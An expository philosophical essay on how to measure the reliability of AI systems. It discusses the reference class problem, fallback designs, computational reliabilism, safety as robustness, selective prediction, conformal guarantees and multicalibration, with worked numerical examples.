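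### When the neighbourhood crosses the detector's boundary

Suppose the barn detector fires correctly on a photograph, and an evaluator makes 100 plausible variants that still show a barn but differ slightly in angle, light and paint. The detector may fire on every variant if the barn is a typical example of the style it detects, but some variants will go to the fallback if the barn is an unusual example.

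Let q be the share of variants on which the detector fires, and f the fallback's accuracy on the rest. The local score is

q + (1 − q)f

In design A, f is 0, because the default is "no barn" and every variant has a barn. In design B, f averages 0.5.

| Variants on which the detector fires | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 85% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 65% |

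An evaluator who uses this method doesn't have to decide whether the branch is a separate process. An answer gets full credit if its input is well inside the range the detector handles, and less credit the closer the input is to the boundary of that range. Researchers often use such distance measures to find the nearest input that would produce a different output, such as how much more a rejected applicant would have to earn to get the loan. The mapping company could run the same kind of search to measure how close each photograph is to the boundary.

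However, the last two rows of the table are hard to accept. The same detector gave the same correct answer in both designs, but design B gets more credit for it because its coin flip is sometimes right about other photographs. Goldman's treatment of Oscar and the dachshund suggests a remedy. Wolves did not count against Oscar because they lacked the features that had prompted his belief. By the same reasoning, variants on which the detector would not fire should not count against an answer that came from the detector. But an evaluator who leaves them out is again treating the detector as a separate process, which step 5 was meant to avoid.

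### Reliability across many possible worlds

Henderson and Horgan would widen the range of cases, since they require a method to succeed across many possible environments, as Athena's does but Fortuna's doesn't. They also emphasise sensitivity to risk. An experienced observer who hears about barn facades will look more carefully, but the mapping company's detector will keep firing as before.

Buijsman thinks they ask for too much. He borrows Peter Graham's example of birds that recognise a mate by the colour of its beak alone, which works where the birds live but would fail in many other possible environments. The same is true of AI systems that do well on the kind of data they learned from. If both can produce justified beliefs, justification does not require success nearly everywhere. He accepts Graham's reply that Fortuna's fault is luck, and sees no need for a wider range of cases to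 explain it.

The opening-hours service supports his side. Its list of 200 checked shops would be wrong in almost any town where shops kept different hours, yet a person in the right town can surely rely on it. Henderson and Horgan could answer that we should evaluate the process of checking a shop's hours and writing them down, which would work in most towns. That is a fair point about how the company built the list, but it helps less with a neural network, because the same training method can produce a good detector from one set of photographs and a poor one from another.

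Reliability over a wide range of environments is also difficult to measure, because there are infinitely many possible environments and it is unclear how much weight each should have.

### Reliability in normal circumstances

Graham's own proposal, in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), is that a process's history determines the range of cases over which its reliability should be measured. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but they exist because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Similarly, a way of forming beliefs has the function of reliably producing true ones if it persists partly because it has done so. Graham adds in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* that functions can come from trial-and-error learning as well as from natural selection. Reliability is then measured in normal conditions, which are those in which the process acquired its function.

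In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He gave this up two years later, partly because he could not say which general beliefs counted or whose they had to be. Graham's account of normality avoids this difficulty because the history of a process does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

Buijsman suspects that the account covers AI systems, because training adjusts them to make fewer errors, but he doubts that it picks out the right cases for them. If normal conditions are those of the training data, they may leave out things that everyone regards as normal. In 2018, for example, researchers put a few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign, and an image recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign. If normal conditions are the ones the designers had in mind, they will be too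 broad when designers are overambitious and too narrow when a system can do more than they intended. This was probably true of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, yet using it for those extra tasks did not by itself make people unjustified. The everyday sense of "normal" also fails to pick out the right cases, since most faces are normal but the face software was accurate for only some of them.

A further obstacle comes from Graham's own account. He considers a person with a device in their brain that produces accurate beliefs about the temperature. In his view, those beliefs lack warrant (justification in a broad sense) unless the person acquired the device in a way that gave it this function for them. Its maker's designing it to be accurate is not enough, so training a model to be accurate may not be enough either. The user's habit of trusting the model could acquire the right function, however.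 If Maria has kept using the opening-hours service because its answers about listed shops proved right, her normal conditions would be questions about such shops, whatever the designers intended.

Graham also divides warrant into grades, so the choice of range is less all-or-nothing. A belief has the lowest grade if it comes from a process that has the right function and is working normally, wherever the believer is. The next grade also requires normal conditions, in which the belief is very likely to be true. A higher grade requires that the belief is true and could not easily have been false, which nearby fakes can prevent. If the barn detector works as it always has in a region full of painted fronts, a user's belief might still earn the lowest grade, but that would be of little use to the mapping company. Graham observes that the fact that Scottish banknotes can buy coffee in Glasgow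 does not make them worth anything in a New Jersey café. He uses the comparison against philosophers who think that reliability somewhere else is enough, by itself, to explain why a belief is justified here.

### Size, distance and luck

Buijsman says that the range must have some minimum size and that nobody may choose it by looking at where the process succeeds. These conditions are meant to stop someone from calling addition a reliable way to multiply because it works for 2 and 2. He does not give the minimum, and he calls setting the range a balancing act. He wants it wide enough to rule out the addition example, but not so wide that we judge a young bird in its nest partly by how it would react to cardboard cutouts. Conee and Feldman could object that he is adjusting the size until the verdicts look right.

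The formula also requires a choice of distance measure. For photographs, comparing pixel by pixel gives odd results. If the camera moves slightly, almost every pixel may change although the scene is the same, while a barn and a perfect facade can produce identical pixels and so be at distance zero. The formula puts both in the neighbourhood but does not specify how many facades to count for each barn. Restricting the neighbourhood to plausible changes doesn't settle this, because a facade may be a plausible alternative in one county and far-fetched in the next. Judging plausibility therefore requires a base rate, and so a choice of which region to count. Buijsman accepts part of this consequence, saying that even an experienced observer would lose justification in a fake-barn district large and varied enough to fill the whole range.

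Finally, he requires that the reliability not be an accident. Fortuna's method fails this test, but a trained system can pass, since training explains why it does well on inputs like those it learned from. He leaves a full account of accidental reliability to future work, and a default answer shows why one is needed. Suppose training leads a system to answer "no barn" whenever its detector is silent, because few of the training photographs show barns. In design A, 9,020 photographs either receive that answer or should receive it, and the system gets 8,550 of them right, or about 95%. Variants of an empty field still contain no barn, so the default also passes the test of similar inputs, and its success is no accident. It therefore meets every condition without using anything in the picture. A user may be justified in believing that there is no barn, but only in the way that someone who knew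 how rare barns were would be justified in believing it without looking.

### A test over near variants

Kelly and colleagues' exam applies a version of the similar-inputs idea. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

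The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for these models fell to 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least once given several tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

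Some of the fall would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The consistency score is also stricter than Buijsman's ratio. A model that gets three of four variants right scores 75% on his measure but fails the family on the exam. The exam's standard is closer to what the philosopher Timothy Williamson calls safety, which requires that the person not believe the same thing falsely in any close case. Buijsman regards safety as a condition for knowledge and wants a weaker condition for justified belief.

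The choice of original questions makes the scores harder to interpret. To exclude questions that were already too easy, Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Past failures therefore helped determine the range, which conflicts with Buijsman's rule that the range must not depend on how well the process does there. The exam is good at finding weak spots, but a user whose questions are more typical may see fewer errors.

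A system can also answer consistently over near variants and still be wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples in which the language model Qwen3-8B answered a problem incorrectly and its answers barely changed when the researchers altered the problem slightly. In other examples, the original answer was right but the answers to the altered versions varied widely. Design A's default is consistent but wrong when the detector misses a barn and all its near variants, because it answers "no barn" every time.

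## What do theories of trust in AI add to a reliability score?

A hospital that buys diagnostic software can rarely count the software's errors on patients who resemble the next one. It has to rely on other evidence, such as how the makers tested the software, what medical knowledge they built into it and whether outside doctors have criticised its results. Computational reliabilism is the philosopher Juan Durán's theory of how such evidence supports belief in an output. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026).

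On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Durán defines reliability as a propensity, not merely a track record, to give true outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", a phrase he takes from Alston. His 2025 draft of *Beyond transparency* had "in most cases" instead, so the final wording makes the need for a range explicit.

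A system owes its reliability to what Durán calls reliability indicators, which are of three types:

- technical performance, including accuracy, validation against data and the handling of errors
- scientific practice, meaning how well the software incorporates accepted theories, concepts and expert knowledge
- the social construction of reliability, through replication, debate, and acceptance or rejection by scientists and the public

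Durán's main example of a system with a high score and poor indicators is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used over 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954, which Durán treats as an accuracy of about 95%, although this kind of score is strictly the chance that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. He objects that the two categories have no connection with any research on crime, so nobody is justified in believing the network's labels.

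The base rate gives a different reason for doubt. If the network really was right about 95% of each group, about 93% of its "criminal" labels would be correct on Wu and Zhang's photographs, but only about 16% would be correct in a population where one person in a hundred belonged to the "criminal" group. Durán's objection would apply whatever these figures were.

### Do the indicators fix the range of cases?

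The technical indicators of reliability mostly assume a given range of cases. To validate a diagnostic program, for example, researchers compare its outputs with the records of earlier patients, and someone has to choose those patients first. Durán says that researchers must agree on whether a validation method suits the data and the purpose, and that the weight of each indicator depends on the context. He also accepts that a system may be only "locally reliable". IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses.

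Debate among scientists can narrow the range of cases. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for covid-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with immune deficiencies. Their criticism set a limit that the system's technical and scientific merits had not. But the criticism came after the system's output, and Durán leaves open how to rank conflicting indicators.

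For a detector with a fallback, we also have to decide what has the propensity. Durán and Formanek compare a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky cup from a bad machine would. Design B fits this comparison poorly, because after its detector correctly finds a barn, the next photograph still has a 90% chance of going to the coin toss.

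*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and software. It treats complementarity, roughly the team's advantage over either partner alone, as one more indicator. This suits a system that hands difficult cases to staff, but the result still depends on which cases are compared, since a team might outperform both partners on routine scans but not on rare ones.

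### Alvarado's objections

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the theory. One is how warrant passes from good methods and competent experts to a particular output, and what property of an indicator could make a system reliable. Durán wrote in a draft that indicators have a "reliability-conferring property", but in the final chapter says that they either have such a property or serve as a means of conferring reliability, and declines to make a strong metaphysical claim. Durán points to the microscope, which people trust because of the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a community able to judge what the observer reports. That seems reasonable, but in design B, the care that engineers took over the detector does not make the coin's answers more reliable.

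Alvarado also argues that an account of a device's reliability must include the device's internal features. A detector with a fallback supports his argument, because two programs could have the same developers, tests and overall score even though only one of them tosses a coin. Durán presents his theory as external to the algorithm, but his technical indicators include the choice of architecture, so he does not completely ignore the algorithm's internal features.

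The remaining problem is opacity about errors. Durán's final chapter refers readers to Alvarado's critique but does not answer it point by point. He discusses errors most fully in a separate defence of the theory against the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that a reliability score can hide "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with software that identifies crime suspects by their faces. If software with an excellent record picks out an innocent person, its score hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks that one such error can be enough to stop judging the software reliable. Durán notes that forensic experts can tolerate a rare mistake when DNA evidence is there to catch it, but that the stakes are higher when the software's match is the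 main evidence.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a real example. Its guidance software was reused from Ariane 4, where it had a good record, but that record didn't cover the new rocket's flight path. The software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's velocities had always stayed within that limit, but Ariane 5's exceeded it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

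Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. If an error was random, the users had "epistemic bad luck" and may go on calling the algorithm reliable. To find out which kind of error it was, they run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, that is strong evidence of a systematic fault. This test works poorly for design B. When a coin toss wrongly gives "barn", a second toss gives "no barn" half the time, and the users would then attribute the error to bad luck, even though the fallback always answers by coin toss.

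For systematic errors, Durán's answer depends on what was wrong with the indicators:

- An indicator may hold only in some conditions. If face recognition fails on people in surgical masks, users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the engineers adapt the software.
- An indicator may be the wrong one, as facial features are for criminality. Users must give it up once a better indicator is available that undermines their belief.
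- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and researchers to check critical outputs and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 faces, of which 100 are masked. It is right about 9,890 of the 9,900 bare faces and 40 of the 100 masked ones. Its overall score is 99.3%, but its score on masked faces is 40%. Durán would judge the masked faces separately, suspending trust in the software for those and keeping it for the rest. Humphreys would count a failure on masked faces against the whole system. They could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether to judge masked faces separately.

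Durán's approach seems right for masks, because anyone can see a mask before the software answers. His claim that NarxCare was reliable for all other cases "but not for Kathryn" is less convincing. We could say the same after any error by making an exception of the person it harmed, which is the single case problem again. "People who collect prescriptions for their pets" is a better class, since researchers can test the software on other members of it. But no choice of class answers Humphreys's objection that a truth ratio gives every error the same weight, when falsely accusing someone of a crime is worse than failing to recognise them at a door.

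### Justified belief without knowledge

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an accurate model can justify a belief without giving its user knowledge. A hospital trains a model to detect covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking the positive and negative images from different collections. The model learns differences between the collections, such as how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. Even if the model is usually right, a correct diagnosis depends partly on how the patient happened to be positioned.

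Vandenburgh compares this with a standard example of statistical evidence. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and an unidentified bus causes a crash. Blaming Blue Bus would be right in most such cases, but its market share does not connect it to this crash, and a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. Some models may provide little better evidence than this. A model that almost never reports a rare disease will usually be right, just as a forecast that is always "no tornado" will.

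He concludes that reliability is not enough for trust, because we should stop inquiring and act on a claim only when we know it. That premise is open to doubt, since a doctor may reasonably start treating a very likely illness while waiting for a test result.

On his account, knowledge requires safety, Williamson's condition that there is no nearby situation in which the person believes the same thing and is wrong. For someone who accepts whatever a model outputs, the relevant situations are similar ones in which the model gives the same output.

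This turns safety into a test of robustness. If a model recognises a gull against water, testers can put a warbler, a land bird, against the same background. If the model still answers "gull", its original answer was unsafe. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues tested covid-19 detectors in a similar way. They combined healthy lungs with background features from covid patients' images, and the detectors performed worse.

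Safety does not require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines one that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also reads an irrelevant y, which is 0 or 1 too, and calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

The model classifies x as 1 when z is above 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model is always right, although y affects its calculation. Safety also doesn't require a model to withstand every conceivable attack, only those that are likely enough where people use it.

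Whether a correct diagnosis is safe can depend on where the detector is used. Suppose a covid-19 detector also flags SARS, a related disease. Where SARS is very rare, the detector's correct diagnoses may be safe. In a hospital with 300 covid patients and 100 SARS patients, a quarter of its positive results would be wrong, and even the correct ones would be unsafe. Vandenburgh suggests that a situation counts as nearby if it is probable enough given the output. But that probability depends on whether we count patients in the ward, the hospital or the city. Baker-Hytch, in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, quotes Williamson's admission that the generality problem "arises for my safety account" as well.

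### A good detector beside a bad fallback

Suppose design B's detector correctly answers "barn" and the user can't see which branch answered. The relevant situations are those in which the software says "barn", and 78.1% of those answers are false. The user's belief is therefore unsafe even though a good detector produced it. The coin's false "barn" answers have the same effect as the facades around Henry's real barn.

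If a label tells the user that the answer came from the detector, only 2% of the relevant answers are false, and the belief is safe if the threshold allows that much error. The same is true in design A without a label. A bad fallback can therefore deprive the user of knowledge when it can give the same answer as the detector and the user can't tell which one produced it.

Design A's default differs because it relies on the rarity of barns, much as the case against Blue Bus relies on the company's market share.

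The threshold makes this contrast less sharp than Vandenburgh needs. If Blue Bus ran 99.99% of the buses, the chance that another company's bus caused the crash could fall below the threshold, and a belief based only on that statistic would count as safe. Understood this way, safety comes close to requiring very high precision among local cases.

### Stated boundaries

The covid-19 detector could have an excellent record in one hospital and fail in another. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, distinguish ensemble-reliability, a system's tendency to give adequate outputs in its original context, from use-reliability, its tendency to do so in a new one. They say that computational reliabilism lacks this distinction, although Durán's remarks on local reliability come close to it.

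Their model is drug development. A molecule is not a treatment by itself. Researchers have to find the dose, timing and patients for which it works, and the limits beyond which it stops working. A doctor then compares a new patient with those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers of machine learning systems to document three similar things:

- the boundaries of reliability, including the intended users, the hardware and the source and quality of the data
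- performance, including results for important subgroups and the reasons for choosing each measure
- function, meaning what the system outputs and what people are supposed to achieve with it

The last item can expose a mistaken range that accuracy figures don't show. One well-known model ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Their death rate in the data was low because hospitals treated them intensively. Staff who decide which patients need care first want to know the risk before treatment, but the data recorded how these patients fared after it.

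For design B, a statement of boundaries could give the style of barn the detector recognises, the base rate in the test region and the score of each branch. A buyer could compare these with its own photographs. The statement would not determine how similar a new region must be to the test region, but the developer would have committed to a range before the buyer's results came in.

### Describing the process before seeing the results

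The process type is harder to state for a language model, because the same model may answer from its training alone, search a database or run a calculation. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) therefore evaluates an "arrangement", which is the model plus the prompts, records, tools and reviewers available for a given task. An arrangement's truth-tracking profile lists the routes through which facts can influence or correct its answers, and how those routes can check one another.

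Reynolds connects this with the generality problem. Suppose a model that searches medical guidelines has a good record, and we describe its process as "answering medical questions". We may then wrongly expect it to do equally well on questions that require a patient's current blood pressure. Describing the process as "answering from retrieved guidelines" would avoid this mistake. Reynolds grants that a careful reliabilist could also choose the narrower description. He proposes deriving it from the routes and fixing it before seeing how the system performs on new tasks.

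He suggests an experiment with two sets of clinical questions. The first set can be answered from guidelines or records, and the second requires a measurement or a judgement about a particular patient. Retrieval should mainly help with the first set, and a measuring tool with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between the routes. He has checked the planned analysis on simulated data, which can't show that real systems behave this way. He also accepts that he could no longer claim the profile predicts performance if a simpler account, based only on what information the system receives, did equally well on new cases.

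The profile also shows why a log of which branch ran may not be enough. A search can return an outdated record, half a passage, or text that only resembles the question. The log would record that the model used retrieval, even though the model never received the facts it needed. A second model that checks the first helps only when it does not make the same mistake. If the first model makes 100 errors and the checker repeats 80 of them, the checker can catch at most 20, however accurate it is on other questions.

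## Can statistics guarantee reliability for every group of cases at once?

Reynolds wants evaluators to fix the description of a process before they see its results. Some statistical methods go further and guarantee in advance that a system's error rate will stay below a chosen limit. Such a guarantee still needs a reference class, and a series of theorems limits which classes it can cover.

### When to abstain

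In selective prediction, a system answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. Chow (1957) worked out when a machine that recognises characters should do this, by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. Suppose that a machine reads handwritten digits on envelopes, that a misread digit costs £1, and that passing a digit to a clerk costs 20p. If the machine is 90% confident, answering has an expected cost of 10p, so it should answer. If it is 60% confident, answering has an expected cost of 40p, so it should call the clerk. If E is the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining, Chow's rule is to answer when

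(1 − confidence) × E < A

which here means whenever confidence is above 80%.

Suppose the machine reads 1,000 digits, 600 with 99% confidence, 300 with 90% and 100 with 60%, and these confidence levels are accurate.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Errors among answered digits | Errors among all digits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | 7.6% | £76 |
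| 90% | 90% | 36 | 4% | 3.6% | £56 |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1% | 0.6% | £86 |

Chow's rule selects the middle row, which has the lowest loss. Plotting errors against coverage, the share of cases the system answers, gives a risk-coverage curve. Researchers still use these curves. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage.

The rule depends on accurate confidence levels. If the machine were right about only 70% of the digits it read with 90% confidence, answering them would cost an average of 30p each, and it should have called the clerk. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. Virani and colleagues point out that a neural network can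 be highly confident and wrong about inputs far from its usual ones, so their "I know" label depends on nearby training examples instead.

### Errors among answers and errors among all cases

The two error columns in the table support different claims. The first is the selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the machine answered. The second is the probability that the machine both answers and is wrong, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage.

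The two measures can rank systems differently. A second machine that answers only 100 of the 1,000 digits and misreads two has a selective risk of 2%, double that of the bottom row, but its generalized risk is 0.2%, a third of that row's. A clerk holding a digit that the machine has read needs to know the selective risk, while someone about to post a letter needs the generalized risk, which is the chance that the machine will misread a digit without anyone noticing.

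Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for telling a patient about a prediction the system has already accepted, and generalized risk for comparing methods over all possible thresholds. Averaging selective risk over thresholds gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Suppose a system ranks 100 cases by confidence and makes one error. If the error comes first, the selective risk is 1/1 when the system answers one case, 1/2 when it answers two, and so on, for an average of 5.2%. If the error comes fiftieth, the average is 0.7%, about a seventh as much. With generalized risk, the averages are 1% and 0.51%. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence, the choice of measure substantially changed the rankings on five of the six data sets.

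Selective prediction can also come with a guarantee. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv found a way to choose a deep network's threshold so that, with high probability, its selective risk stays within a limit. But the limit applies to answered cases as a whole, so the errors may all fall on one kind of case.

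### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction gives a range of possible answers instead of abstaining. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has records of 199 earlier patients and wants to predict how far a drug will lower each new patient's blood pressure.

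1. It trains any model it likes on 100 of the records.
2. It uses the model to predict the results of the other 99 patients, and notes the size of each error.
3. It takes the 90th smallest error, say 6 mmHg.
4. For each new patient, it reports the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains her true result. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce wide intervals. Statisticians also call this 90% "coverage", but it is different from the share of cases a system answers.

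The guarantee is an average over patients. If one patient in ten is under 25, the intervals could be right for every older patient and wrong for every younger one, and the hospital's claim of 90% would still be true. Likewise, a system whose fallback handles a tenth of the cases could meet a 90% guarantee with the detector always right and the fallback always wrong.

### Why no useful guarantee holds at every input

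A patient would prefer a 90% guarantee for people exactly like her. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that rules this out. If a method guarantees a fixed success rate at every input, whatever the population is like, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except for inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

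The reason is that if the hospital measures age, weight and history finely enough, no two patients match exactly, so it has no earlier results for this patient's combination. Unless it assumes that similar patients respond similarly, it can't rule out that the drug works quite differently for this patient. The only safe interval would include every possible result, which would make it useless. With suitable assumptions about similarity, a method can approach the guarantee as it gets more data.

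Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% success in every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients, however someone defines the group. A crude method meets this requirement with intervals that miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss falls in one such group, at most 5% of that group is affected. But intervals with a 99.5% success rate are usually far wider than intervals with a 95% rate, and they prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude one when inputs don't recur.

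### Guarantees for a chosen list of groups

Useful guarantees become possible once someone lists the groups. If the groups don't overlap, the hospital can run the procedure separately for each, for example for men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a margin for every listed group that a patient belongs to, and use the widest. For a smoker under 25, the margins might be 11 mmHg for under-25s, 8 for smokers and 6 for all patients, so the hospital would report its prediction for her plus or minus 11.

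*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) objects that this can be impossible to compute and can give much wider intervals than necessary, and proposes a more efficient method. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a randomised version of that method achieves exactly the chosen success rate in every listed group. It also analyses a simpler method whose guarantee weakens as groups get rarer, so that the possible shortfall for a group with 1% of the population is ten times that for a group with 10%.

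These methods avoid part of the reference class problem. If the intervals are right for 90% of all patients, 90% of under-25s and 90% of smokers, we can judge a young smoker's interval by any of these three classes and get the same success rate. The methods achieve this by widening the intervals where their predictions are poor. But the guarantee doesn't cover young smokers as a group. If they make up no more than a tenth of the under-25s and no more than a tenth of the smokers, every one of their intervals could be wrong. To extend the guarantee to them, someone has to add "young smokers" to the list of groups.

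Reliability is harder to guarantee for Buijsman's groups of similar inputs when the inputs have many features. Barber and colleagues consider every group made up of the inputs within some distance of a point. They prove that with n examples and at least 2n + 1 features, no method can do essentially better than the crude one if the guarantee has to hold under slightly weaker assumptions about how the data arise. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 features, so 511 example pictures would be too few to do essentially better under those assumptions.

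*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input, such as the group of real barns that a detector missed. A default answer then can't pass merely because barns are rare. In the mapping company's example, "no barn" is right for 95% of the photographs that reach the fallback, so always answering "no barn" would satisfy a 90% guarantee for those photographs overall. But if the company also requires 90% success on the barns among them and 90% on the rest, a fallback that can't tell the two apart must include "barn" in at least 90% of its answers and "no barn" in at least 90%, so at least 80% of its answers must be "barn or no barn". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests treating answers that include too many possibilities as abstentions, which seems right here.

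### Multicalibration

Many systems give a probability instead of a range. Suppose a model predicts each patient's probability of returning to hospital within 12 weeks. It is consistent with a group S, to within a margin ε, when

|average prediction in S − share of S who return| ≤ ε

A model is multicalibrated with respect to a list of groups when it is consistent with every group on the list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 and proved that such a model always exists, even when the groups overlap. In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert explain how to find one. We start with any model and look for a listed group on which its average prediction is wrong by more than ε. We then shift the model's predictions for that group by the size of the gap, and repeat.

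This process has to end because each correction reduces the model's average squared error. If the group makes up a share μ of the population and the gap is g, the reduction is μg². For a group with 10% of the patients and a gap of 20 percentage points, that is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The average squared error of a probability is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 250 corrections of this size.

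The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a long list of groups needs little more data than a short one. Rare groups require more data, because the evaluator needs enough of their members to estimate how often the outcome occurs.

### One person and many people

Roth and Tolbert separate the reference class problem for one individual from the problem "at scale". For the first, they use a version of a well-known case about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class we put him in. (The figures do settle the matter if we combine them, since nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers unless Alfred was one of both. But data seldom fit together so conveniently.)

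Two models might be consistent with the data on every group anyone has checked and still make very different predictions about many people. A hospital that sends nurses to the homes of its highest-risk patients would then visit different people depending on which model it used.

Roth and Tolbert show that the disagreement itself reveals an error. Suppose that, among all patients for whom the second model's prediction is more than ε higher than the first's, the first model's predictions average 20% and the second's 50%. If 45% of these patients return to hospital, the first model is wrong by 25 points and the second by 5. If 35% return, both are wrong by 15. Whatever the true share, at least one model is wrong by at least half the gap. These patients therefore form a new group for the list, and correcting a model on that group reduces its squared error.

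Repeating this step brings the models' predictions closer together. For two models with squared errors of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points would make them agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The estimate leaves out constant factors, but it doesn't grow with the number of facts recorded about each person.

This is an advance for a hospital with thousands of patients, which no longer has to choose arbitrarily between two equally good models. But Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that it doesn't tell Alfred his probability. The models may still disagree about 5% of people, and he could be one of them. Even where they agree, they may both be wrong about a group that neither model's predictions pick out. The procedure also helps only with the insurer's kind of question, and doesn't answer Conee and Feldman's.

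### Can a deep network find the right class by itself?

Buchholz (2023) argues in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that some neural networks can overcome the problem without a list. One of his examples is the trial of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport with 427.7 grams of heroin. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on eight trips. It first multiplied 427.7 by eight, treating Shonubi as the only member of his class, but that judgment did not stand. A later estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to the classes of all smugglers there and of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge.

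The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrow classes have few members, and a traditional statistical model with many variables tends to fit a small sample too closely and predict new cases badly. Buchholz points out that many large networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. A network that classifies images can use every pixel, which makes its starting class very narrow. Training then appears to favour simple solutions that give irrelevant features little or no weight. He concludes that such networks can sometimes find a narrow class defined only by relevant features.

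Buchholz limits this claim to certain settings with a lot of data, and accepts that training can settle on a poor solution and that slight changes to an input can fool some networks. Roth and Tolbert reject even the limited claim, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same people. This objection seems strong, since the networks should mostly agree if training found the right class for each person. Buchholz could reply that he needs only accurate predictions in favourable settings, but researchers measure that accuracy on test data that someone had to choose.

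### Reliability relative to a class of tests

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that calibration is always relative to a class of tests, and does not look for a single right class. It treats a forecast as a price at which the forecaster would buy or sell a bet. The forecast is good relative to a "Sceptic" with limited information if that Sceptic can't reliably make money by betting at that price.

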